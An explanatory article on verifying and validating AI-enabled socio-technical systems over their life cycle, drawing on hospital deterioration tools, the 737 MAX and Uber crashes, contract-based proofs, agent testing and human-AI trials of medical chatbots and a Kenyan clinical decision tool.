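# Verification and validation of socio-technical systems with learning AI components over their life cycle

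## What is being checked, and when

Engineers use verification and validation to decide whether a product is fit to use. Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, and validation checks that it does what its users, and the people it affects, need in the setting where they use it. Engineers developed both for products that stay the same after delivery. Hospitals, transport operators, armed forces and software companies now have to apply them to systems with an AI component that learns from data and may keep changing after release. The effects of such a system on people depend on the software, who uses it, the rules for its use and the kind of organisation in which it is used. The problem is how to show that this whole arrangement behaves safely and ethically, and how to keep showing it for as long as the system is in use.

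### Building the product right, building the right product

In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished verification from validation with two questions that still appear in textbooks such as *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. The question for verification is "am I building the product right?", and for validation it is "am I building the right product?"

The answers can differ because the people who write specifications can make mistakes. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, treat a specification as a proposed solution to a problem, which may or may not solve it. They call a system dependable if it agrees with its specification and useful if it meets the actual need. Verification compares one description with another, such as a design with the code, and a precise enough specification leaves no room for dispute about whether a behaviour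 is acceptable. Validation compares a description or a running system with what people need, which requires human judgement, and people may misunderstand each other or disagree.

A system can do well on one check and badly on the other, as happened in Thailand with screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 images from the national screening programme, all of them gradable, or clear enough to judge. By then, algorithms of this type had reached specialist-level accuracy. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses using such a system at eleven Thai clinics. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*,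 they found during visits over eight months that poor lighting led to ungradable images, and that network problems delayed screening or forced clinics to reschedule appointments.

All of this is consistent with the accuracy results. An algorithm of this kind meets a requirement such as "grade clear images as well as a specialist does". But the clinics needed a result for each patient, using the rooms and network connections they had. Better lamps and cables could partly fix the tool's problems, so "fails" may be a strong word. Still, further testing on clear images would not have uncovered those problems.

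"Validation" has several meanings, so a statement that a product has "passed validation" does not make clear what was checked. The stated aim of the 2019 comparison was to validate the algorithm, but in Boehm's terms it was closer to verification. It was a component test, meaning a test of the AI model or software alone, without its real users and setting. Machine-learning developers often use "validation" to mean tuning a model during training. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises medical device makers against that use in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). For the FDA, validating a device that contains AI includes establishing that it consistently meets its performance specifications, which is part of what Boehm would call verification, and that it works safely and effectively in the hands of its users. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy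 and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), a report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, instead connects verification with model design and validation with model evaluation.

### The V-model and its assumption

The V-model, which German and American engineers developed independently in the 1980s, is the standard picture of when these checks happen. The left leg of the V runs down from the users' needs, through the specification of the whole system and the design of its subsystems, to the specification of single components. Programmers write the code at the bottom. Going up the right leg, testers check each component, then the subsystems, then the whole system, and at the top users try the delivered product. Each test checks the result against the description at the same height on the left. Reviewers also compare the descriptions on the left with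 one another, so checking starts well before there is anything to run.

Teams that build machine-learning software do not always follow this fully. Practitioners in *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) agreed that testing is critical, but it was unclear who was responsible for it at the component, subsystem and system levels. For most of them, validating the system meant measuring whether a project had changed the company's key metrics, typically with an A/B test, in which two groups of users receive different versions. This is narrower than Boehm's question, because a key metric can rise as the company wanted even if users needed something else.

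The larger difficulty is that the V-model ends at delivery. The classic version does not cover operation, maintenance or disposal, so evidence from the right leg holds only while the product stays as it was when it was tested. For ordinary software, it is reasonable to assume that the product will stay the same until somebody changes the code. When developers do change it, under an older US federal standard from NIST, the national standards institute, they repeat selected verification and validation tasks, in a depth that depends on the size and complexity of the change. This rule works as long as somebody knows that the software has changed.

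### Where the system ends

A socio-technical system consists of people, organisations, rules and technology that together produce an outcome. Levene and colleagues classify the principles of trustworthy AI as technical, socio-technical or social, though they add that the borders are often blurred. Robustness against unexpected inputs is technical, algorithmic fairness is socio-technical, and accountability, meaning clarity about who is responsible for the outputs, is social. Anyone checking a socio-technical system must first decide what counts as part of it.

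In a constructed example, a hospital installs a tool that estimates each patient's risk of sudden deterioration. When the estimate passes a threshold, the tool alerts a nurse, who examines the patient and calls a doctor if necessary. Every quarter the developers retrain the tool's model on newer patient records.

Epic, an American maker of hospital record software, released its Deterioration Index in 2017, and hundreds of hospitals have adopted it. When *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* examined the index at eight hospitals in the Midwest, the best score at which to intervene was still unclear, and Epic had not reported how the index performed by race, ethnicity, age or sex.

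In the constructed hospital, the narrowest boundary contains only the model. The test then checks whether the model's estimates match what later happened to the patients, which the FDA calls standalone performance. This test is fairly cheap and easy to repeat, but its result depends on which point in a patient's stay the data come from. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined how well Epic's model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before clinicians recognise it. Accuracy was measured as how often the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher risk than one who does not, so guessing scores 50%. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that the model scored 62% on data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% on data from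 before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The researchers suspect that some of the model's input data reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. In Smith's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Tjandra says that data from after clinicians suspect sepsis can make the model look strong without showing that it would help anyone.

Epic answered that other organisations had studied the same model within different workflows and published benefits for patients. Both findings can be true. A model that adds little to what an attentive doctor already suspects might still speed up treatment on a ward where its alerts trigger a fixed routine, but testing the model alone cannot show whether it does.

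The next boundary includes the nurses. At this boundary, the FDA would have manufacturers ask whether the intended user performs at least as well with the device as alone or with another device. The user's performance may not improve when the model's score does. *MEWS++*, a paper on predicting deterioration, cites earlier research that found staff respond more slowly as the number of alarms requiring no action rises. In the constructed hospital, a retrained model could detect more deteriorating patients but also raise many more false alarms. Nurses might then respond more slowly, leaving patients worse off.

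The widest boundary includes the ward, its management and its rules, such as how many nurses work at night, who sets the threshold, who may silence an alert, and whether a doctor has to come when called. If managers cut a night post because the tool is now "watching", neither a test of the model nor a test with nurses at daytime staffing levels will detect the change. Accidents at this level can happen without any part failing. The FDA's definition of a user already extends to this level, including administrators and others who decide how to deploy a device and how it fits into care. But a study with a wider boundary takes longer, its results are more open to dispute, and a hospital could hardly repeat it every quarter. In practice the hospital will probably need some evidence at each level, and it has to say which level each piece belongs to.

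### What can change after the test

An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes after release. Levene and colleagues list adaptability as one of the features that distinguish machine learning from conventional software, because a model that takes in new data may respond differently to the same input. The AI part of a system can change in four ways, which affect testing very differently.

- Periodic retraining happens at intervals. Developers fit the model again on newer data and then swap it in, as in the constructed hospital. There can be good reason for it. In *Development and validation of an early warning model for hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, repeated updating kept the model well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks went on matching the actual rates. The new version exists before it goes live, so somebody can test it first.
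- Online learning goes on continuously. The model adjusts itself after each case, or each small batch of cases, while it is in service. There may be no pause in which to test, and a test result describes a model that has since moved on. The FDA encourages manufacturers who are considering automatic or continuous updates to discuss them with the agency early in development.
- Stored memory or context changes behaviour while the model itself stays fixed. The software keeps notes, earlier exchanges or documents and feeds them in along with each new input. Suppose the constructed tool kept a record of the alerts that nurses had dismissed and used it when it issued new ones. Two wards with identical models could then receive different warnings about identical patients.
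- A supplier's silent update is a change that the user does not hear about. If the hospital rents its model over a network, the supplier can replace it overnight. Nothing in the hospital's own records changes, and a rule that staff must repeat their checks after every change has nothing to set it off.

One response is to test a frozen version, with a fixed configuration of model, prompts, tools and settings that testers can treat as a single object. Under a related safeguard in the FDA's draft, manufacturers should describe any differences between the tested and released versions of the model and assess how those differences could affect safety and effectiveness. The agency also wants assurance that nobody has opportunistically adjusted the model based on the test data.

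The people and surroundings keep changing after the software is frozen. Experienced nurses leave and new ones arrive. The hospital starts to admit sicker patients, or the laboratory buys a new analyser. The FDA uses the term data drift for changes in the systems that supply a device's inputs, and notes that users may not see them. Using the tool can also change how staff behave. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes research into why Epic's sepsis model performs better in some hospitals than in others, using more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. A single hospital whose patients and routines change over the years may see a similar spread in performance even if it never changes the model.

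### From requirements to retirement

Because so much can change after release, current guidance covers a system's whole life. Levene and colleagues describe a cycle from inception to retirement in which developers may return to any earlier stage. The FDA's guidance likewise runs from design to decommissioning. It is non-binding and still a draft nearly two years after publication. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had put the final version among its top priorities for fiscal 2027.

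In the hypothetical hospital, the cycle starts with requirements: staff decide what counts as deterioration, how early a warning has to come, how many false alarms nurses can tolerate, and for which groups of patients the tool must work equally well. Validation starts here too, because every later verification can miss a mistake in the requirements. Developers then collect records, train a model and set aside separate data for the component test. The FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and suggests that three or more geographically diverse sites may be appropriate. Trials with nurses follow, then installation, staff training and the choice of a threshold.

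Once the tool is in operation, staff monitor its performance, and each quarter the retrained model is tested again. When the hospital finally switches the tool off, nurses who have worked with its alerts for years will have to spot deterioration without them. Because this changes the socio-technical system, someone should check that the ward works without the tool.

### The form of a complete claim

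The claim "the tool is safe" is too vague to check. A complete claim specifies the version, the users, the conditions and the period. The users and conditions together make up the operating conditions, meaning the users, tasks, places and inputs for which somebody has judged the system acceptable. For the constructed hospital, a complete claim might be that the model released in January, with its current threshold and alert screen, is acceptable when trained nurses use it for adult patients on the two medical wards, at normal staffing levels, until the end of March.

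A claim in this form makes clear which changes would invalidate it, such as a new threshold, a move to the children's ward, or a winter in which half the nurses are temporary staff. The date matters because some changes are invisible to the people on the ward. Since the model is retrained quarterly, a claim about a particular version can hold for at most three months of use. The hospital can repeat its validation four times a year, or it can try to support a claim about the process that produces and approves new versions. The second kind of claim is harder to establish because it covers models that do not exist yet.

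## Why safe parts can make an unsafe system

Engineers who work on system safety reject the inference that the whole ward is safe if the model predicts well, the nurses know their job and the network stays up. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a leading author in the field, treats safety as an emergent property, meaning one that arises from the way parts interact and can't be found by examining a single part. On this view, an accident can happen while every part meets its specification.

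Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. AUC, or "area under the curve", is the accuracy measure that researchers used for Epic's sepsis model. They agree that component tests are necessary but argue that reliability and safety are different properties. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, while a system is safe if it avoids a defined set of losses, such as deaths, in the conditions where people use it. Making a part more reliable may not make the system safer, and may even make it less safe, as when a more accurate classifier makes a harmful surveillance system more effective.

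A weakness of this argument is that an investigator can find some interaction to blame after any accident, so it could explain every accident without helping to predict any. It helps engineers only if they can identify particular interactions in advance. Two well-documented accidents illustrate the kinds of interactions they would have had to look for.

### A function carried over from another aircraft

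The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators linked both crashes to an automated flight control function called MCAS (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, 2019). MCAS acted on faulty data from a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air, and repeatedly forced the nose down.

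Because a sensor failed, this is not a pure case of safe parts making an unsafe whole. But MCAS responded to the false reading as designed, and one bad sensor should not bring down an airliner. The first two safety issues listed in the FAA's (2021) review of the aircraft were features of the design: the use of a single sensor and the way MCAS reset itself and repeated its command.

The FAA asked a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities how such a design had passed certification. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), covers the certification and does not investigate the crashes. The panel found that Boeing had reused data, architecture and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without examining closely enough whether they suited the new one as a whole. A previous version of MCAS had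 flown on a tanker based on the Boeing 767, and it differed from the MAX version in important ways.

MCAS also changed during development. Its designers first intended it for tight turns at high speed and later extended it to low speeds. According to Bellamy (2019), its lookup table used the tanker's high-speed values, and the low-speed values were added during the MAX's flight tests. The panel's chair called the result a much more aggressive system, but the preliminary safety assessment did not mention the extension. The panel had no concerns about the high-speed function in normal operation, so the older evidence may well have been sound, but it was about a different function. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing was under business pressure and argued to regulators that the tanker's record was sufficient.

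Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft only has to reassess the changed areas and the areas that the change affects. The panel concluded that Boeing had followed this process and that it worked for separate changes. However, the process dealt poorly with the changes' cumulative effects and with human factors in the cockpit. Boeing's hazard assessment assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that a pilot would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, but the crews on the accident flights did not. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft operating manual during certification, so the FAA board that judges training needs did not fully know what the function did.

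The behaviour of MCAS changed while its name stayed the same, and people went on citing evidence about the earlier version. MCAS did not learn from data, but retraining a model carries the same risk. In the constructed hospital, April's model will have the same name and alert screen as January's, so people could mistake evidence about January's model for evidence about April's.

### A test car and its last safeguard

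On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table is based on the NTSB's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

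| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Did not expect her to enter the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | By turns an unknown object and a vehicle | Predicted that she was standing still or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Made the same two predictions again |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
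| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's lane | Could no longer steer around her, and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the history of the woman's movements, so it treated her as a series of new objects, many of them apparently stationary, as she walked across the road. Uber had deliberately included the one-second pause because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. If a crash had become unavoidable, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. It also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever it was driving. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the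 trip.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors; the company could review operators' conduct on video but rarely did. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that its self-driving unit had neither a standalone safety division nor a formal safety plan.

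The operator faced a charge of negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues see her as an example of what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. In Elish's analogy, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when the larger system fails, whether or not they could have prevented it.

The term fits this case only in part, because the operator was breaking her instructions and, on the NTSB's finding, probably could have prevented the death. But Elish's idea concerns who is held responsible, and that can be someone who did make a mistake. When checking such a system, it is more useful to ask whether people can do the operator's task. Under Uber's procedures, she had to watch a machine that mostly drove itself, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. Kroll and colleagues cite research from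 1983 on why people make poor backups for automation: without active control, they become complacent and lose track of the situation. The car's design made one person's attention the main safeguard in an emergency, and the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk that it would lapse.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the object's classification changed, and braked hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The company also left the Volvo's own emergency braking on and put a second operator back in the car. None of these changes needed a better sensor, and someone with a reason to check what the software's design assumed about the operator, and what the operator assumed about the software, could have proposed them all before the crash.

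### Searching for the interaction in advance

Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for asking that question while a system is still being designed. It is based on her accident model, STAMP. As Kroll and colleagues describe it, STAMP treats a system as a hierarchy of control. Each controller acts on the parts below it and receives feedback from them, and the hierarchy extends up to managers and regulators. The analyst asks which control actions could be unsafe, rather than which parts might break. For the hypothetical hospital, the analysis could run as follows.

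1. The analyst first names the losses, the outcomes that the system must prevent. The main one is that a patient dies or suffers lasting harm from a deterioration that the ward could have treated.
2. Next come the hazards, states of the system that lead to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. Here the hazard is that a patient is deteriorating and nobody who can treat them will arrive in time. Suppose that treatment has to start within 90 minutes of the first abnormal readings. This becomes a requirement on the ward as a whole.
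3. The analyst then draws the control structure. Managers set staffing levels and the alert threshold, developers release models, the tool alerts the nurse, the nurse calls the doctor, and the doctor treats the patient. Feedback runs the other way, from the patient's readings through the record to the tool. The drawing exposes a gap, because no signal tells the developers when the doctor arrived.
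4. For each control action, the analyst looks for ways in which it could be unsafe. It may be missing when needed, or present when it does harm. It may come too early, too late or in the wrong order, or it may stop too soon or go on too long. For the alert, one unsafe control action is that the tool warns the nurse when less time remains than the nurse and doctor need.
5. Finally, the analyst works out causal scenarios, meaning the ways in which this could come about.

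In one scenario, on an ordinary night, a nurse takes a patient's readings at 2:00 and enters them at 2:40, after finishing her round. The tool recalculates every hour, so its alert, which is correct, comes at 3:00. The nurse reaches the bed at 3:10 and calls the doctor. The doctor is on another ward and arrives at 3:40, 100 minutes after the readings and ten minutes too late.

Every part has met its specification, unlike in the two accidents. The hospital's rules allow 60 minutes for entering readings, 60 between calculations, 15 for the nurse to respond and 30 for the doctor to arrive. Together, these allow a delay of 165 minutes. This alert would even count as a success in the component test, since the model predicted a high risk for a patient who did deteriorate.

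Having the bedside monitor write readings into the record within five minutes, and recalculating at once, would work better than retraining the model or lowering its threshold. The longest permitted delay would fall to 50 minutes with the same model and staff. Retraining the model to be more accurate would not solve the problem and could make it worse, because a new version might score higher by waiting for a laboratory result and then warn even later. A lower threshold would bring some alerts forward but cause more false alarms.

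Safety researchers disagree about how much added controls help. The sociologist Charles Perrow attributed accidents in complex systems to their complexity, and an added control is one more part that can interact with the others. Leveson argues, and Kroll and colleagues agree, that a control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and check it against that model, but that the best option is to redesign the system so that the hazard cannot arise. On the ward, a second alarm for late alerts would be an added control, while entering readings automatically would be a redesign that removes a step.

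STPA produces scenarios without estimating how often they will occur. Leveson regards such probabilities as unknowable, but a hospital with a limited budget still has to decide which scenario to deal with first. An analysis also covers only what the analyst put in the diagram. Kroll and colleagues warn that a more detailed diagram makes it easier to mistake a completed analysis for a safe system. They leave open whether the method needs changes for AI, whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written rules.

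### What a proof can and cannot settle

Engineers who verify safety-critical software can reasonably reply that the failure on the ward happened because nobody added up four numbers. In their view, safe parts make an unsafe system when nobody has written the parts' specifications to fit together, and there are methods for making them fit.

In compositional verification, each component has a contract. The contract consists of an assumption about what the component receives and a guarantee about what it delivers as long as the assumption holds. Let *E* stand for what the engineers assume about the outside world, *G*₁ to *G*ₙ for the guarantees of the components, and *P* for the property that the whole system must have. The engineers prove that

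*E* and *G*₁ and … and *G*ₙ together imply *P*,

and that each component's assumption follows from *E* and the guarantees of the other components. They can do this without looking inside the components, which keeps the proof manageable in large systems. A separate check must show that each component honours its contract.

On the ward, the guarantees are the four time limits and *P* is "the doctor arrives within 90 minutes". The proof fails with limits of 60, 60, 15 and 30 minutes, and the ordinary night above is a counterexample. It succeeds with the redesigned limits. The method can prove a safety property of the whole system from the contracts of its parts, provided that each part meets its contract, but two of the four contracts are promises about what a nurse and a doctor will do.

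In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) built a software copilot for an air taxi. The copilot compares three position sensors and warns the pilot when one seems unreliable. The pilot can accept or reject the warning. The researchers wrote contracts stating what the software and the pilot must each do, and proved nine properties of the team that depend on these contracts. One is that the sensor in use does not change if the pilot rejects the warning. The work also uncovered errors. For example, the software recommended a replacement sensor without checking that it was reliable.

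The nine properties hold if both the software and the pilot meet their requirements. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that nobody can strictly place requirements on a human. The pilot's contract describes expected behaviour. An interface can enforce some of that behaviour, for example by greying out a command when it should not be used, but it cannot make a pilot answer.

The successor system, described by Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, is designed never to warn the pilot about normal position errors and always to warn about dangerous ones. In two bands between these, it learns from the pilot's reactions whether that pilot wants a warning, and the display shows what it has learned. The contracts cover the two fixed ends of the scale and the exchange of messages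 with the pilot. The formal model leaves out the learning, so no proof shows that the software learns the right preference. This division is sensible because the contracts fix what the software must do in the cases that matter most and leave it free to adapt elsewhere.

Ganeriwala and colleagues then let the modelled pilot stay silent after a warning, and two system requirements failed. The first requires the pilot to respond. The second limits when an unreliable sensor may remain in use, and the analysis tool produced a two-step counterexample to it in which a reliable sensor is available, the pilot says nothing, and the system stays with the unreliable one. To fix this, the design lets the software switch sensors by itself after five seconds of silence if the error is within a safety threshold. The researchers tested switching without pilot input in a flight simulator. For the learning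 experiments, they used a pilot scripted to expect a warning whenever the error reached a set level, which left out the effects of tiredness and distraction.

The assumption that the pilot will answer resembles Boeing's assumption that pilots would act immediately and Uber's reliance on an attentive operator. The proof puts this assumption in writing and shows which safety properties are lost if it is false, but does not make it any more likely to be true. With the assumption written down, somebody can test it in trials with real users.

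### Agents and their missing contracts

Contracts also require interfaces that engineers can describe precisely. Such descriptions are harder to write for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps using software tools and stored memory. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Component Testing* that an agent's parts often communicate in natural language. That language then serves as a contract, but it has no formal specification and can change unnoticed. They describe five mismatches between agents and the assumptions of classical testing in its simplest form.

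- Determinacy: a repeated test should give the same result, but an agent may take a different route each time. Testers have to decide how much variation is acceptable.
- Decomposition: tests of components, plus some tests of their connections, should support a claim about the whole. With agents, failures often come from the way planning, memory, tools and users work together.
- Specification: requirements should be explicit, but an instruction such as "escalate appropriately" depends on the context.
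- Environment: testers should be able to hold the surroundings steady, but agents depend on outside services, changing data and people's reactions.
- Time: testers should be able to establish correctness before release, but an agent's behaviour can drift as its memory, tools and workflows change.

Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that not all of this is new. Engineers of physical control systems have long dealt with changing surroundings, and testers of distributed software have long dealt with results that vary between runs. Component tests, hazard analysis and change control remain useful, but none of them is enough by itself to support a claim about an agent's whole course of action.

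Mirto and colleagues sorted 262 papers from January 2019 to March 2026 by their main concern. The largest group, with 105 papers, is about whether an agent behaves competently and consistently. Another 61 papers are about safety, 47 about the interaction of several agents, and 35 about evidence for regulators. The smallest group, with 14 papers, is about whether a judgement stays valid over time.

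Mirto and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies, and a single reviewer selected them, so the 14 papers could contain stronger evidence than the 105. The imbalance itself looks fairly solid, because a second reviewer who independently sorted the same papers put 104 in the largest group and 10 in the smallest. It is also recent. Validity over time was the main concern of 7 of the 53 papers published before 2025, but of only 7 of the 209 published since, as studies evaluating language-model agents multiplied. The system under study involves no human in 190 of the 262 papers and does not adapt in 209 of them. Most of this literature therefore offers little help with the nurses or the quarterly retraining, and the hospital's claim depends on both.

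## What happens when people and AI are tested together

A joint trial measures what people achieve when they use an AI tool. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) places such trials in the middle of three layers of evaluation. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including its training data. The human interaction layer covers whether the system does its job at the point of use, for whom it works well, and what side effects it has on its users. The systemic impact layer covers the structures around the system, from a labour market to the provision of care in one clinic. For misinformation, evaluators would ask how often the system gets facts wrong, then whether readers believe the errors, and then whether public trust in the media suffers.

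These layers roughly match the three boundaries around the constructed hospital's tool: the model, the nurses and the ward. In 2023, most safety evaluations of generative AI covered only the model. Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, put the shares at 85.6% for capability, 9.1% for human interaction and 5.3% for systemic impact. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, reviewed more than 200 evaluations published up to December 2023 and found the same imbalance. Mirto and colleagues' more recent survey shows a similar one in research on agents.

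This imbalance would matter less if capability tests predicted how well people do with a system, since they are much cheaper than joint trials.

### Where the right answer was lost

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues compared the two kinds of test directly. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illness at home, from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

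The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a response to each and naming the conditions behind that choice.

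When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best response in fewer than 44.2%. They chose responses about as well as the control group but were worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition (the chance of naming one divided by the chance of not naming one) were 1.76 times as high.

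The drop from 94.9% to 34.5% may exaggerate the problem. One correct condition was enough to score and wrong ones carried no penalty, so longer lists were more likely to score, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of response allowed only one answer, and the drop there was smaller, from 56.3% to about 43%. Even on this measure, people with a model did no better than people without one.

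The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, which is 18 to 32 percentage points below the models' results on the full text. At least another 31 points were lost between the model's suggestions and the participant's final answer.

The first loss came partly from what people left out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Two participants with the haemorrhage scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the participant told to seek emergency care had written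 that the headache came on suddenly, though Bean and colleagues count the different advice as inconsistency. Patients may not know that such a detail matters, which is why doctors ask about it.

The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

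### Why cheaper tests missed the problem

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two common substitutes for a joint trial would have predicted these results. They first gave the models 236 questions from medical licensing exams about the same ten conditions. The models mostly reached the usual pass mark of 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. For several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Exam questions supply the important facts and a list of possible answers, so they don't test whether a model can get the facts from a patient or whether the patient will understand the reply.

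The other substitute was a simulated user, GPT-4o, told to play a patient with no medical knowledge and consult each of the three models ten times per scenario. These simulated patients chose the best response in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, well above the human results. The gap varied, so testers could not correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. When simulated patients chose the best response ten percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, real participants did so only two or three points more often. For naming conditions, the simulated and human results were unrelated. The simulated patients were also too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the best response or none did.

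Later research on customer-service tasks suggests why. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 language models simulating users on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and pushed back less often when a conversation went wrong. A tester who relied on them would miss much of the first loss in the medical study. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for *Lost in Simulation* and found that simulated users made an agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Simulated users are still useful for quick, repeatable comparisons between versions, but a good score with them is weak evidence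 about real users, and weaker for some groups than others.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and far stronger models have appeared since. A model that asks better questions could reduce the first loss. The second loss depends more on how the user understands the reply. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better models will lead to better results with real users.

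Two 2026 studies of a newer product leave this question open. *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* (Pye, 2026) reports on a test of a health tool that OpenAI had begun to release in January. The tool failed to direct users to medical attention in more than half of the emergency cases. The cases were hypothetical scenarios written by clinicians, according to Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room*. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), attributes part of the measured failure to the test's format. It had no human participants, so the dispute is about how to run a capability test.

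### One tool, from its advice to its patients

Participants in the Oxford-led study acted out an illness, and the researchers scored their answers rather than their health. Research at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, examined how a tool called AI Consult affected real patients. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training. As the officer fills in the patient's record, AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o and displays a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must acknowledge a red alert, but they can then ignore the advice.

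*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda's quality team first reviewed 100 responses from an earlier version of the tool, rating 85 better than neutral and none harmful. But clinicians had to click a button to get this advice, and they used the tool in only about 60% of visits. They also often did not act on correct advice, so Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background.

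From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. The study covers 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, from March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

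In the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been due to chance. At the start, 35 to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the alerts often came too slowly, so they made the software faster. They also coached clinicians and showed them how their performance compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Because Penda changed several things at once, the study cannot show how much the coaching contributed. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so a test of GPT-4o alone would not have revealed this improvement.

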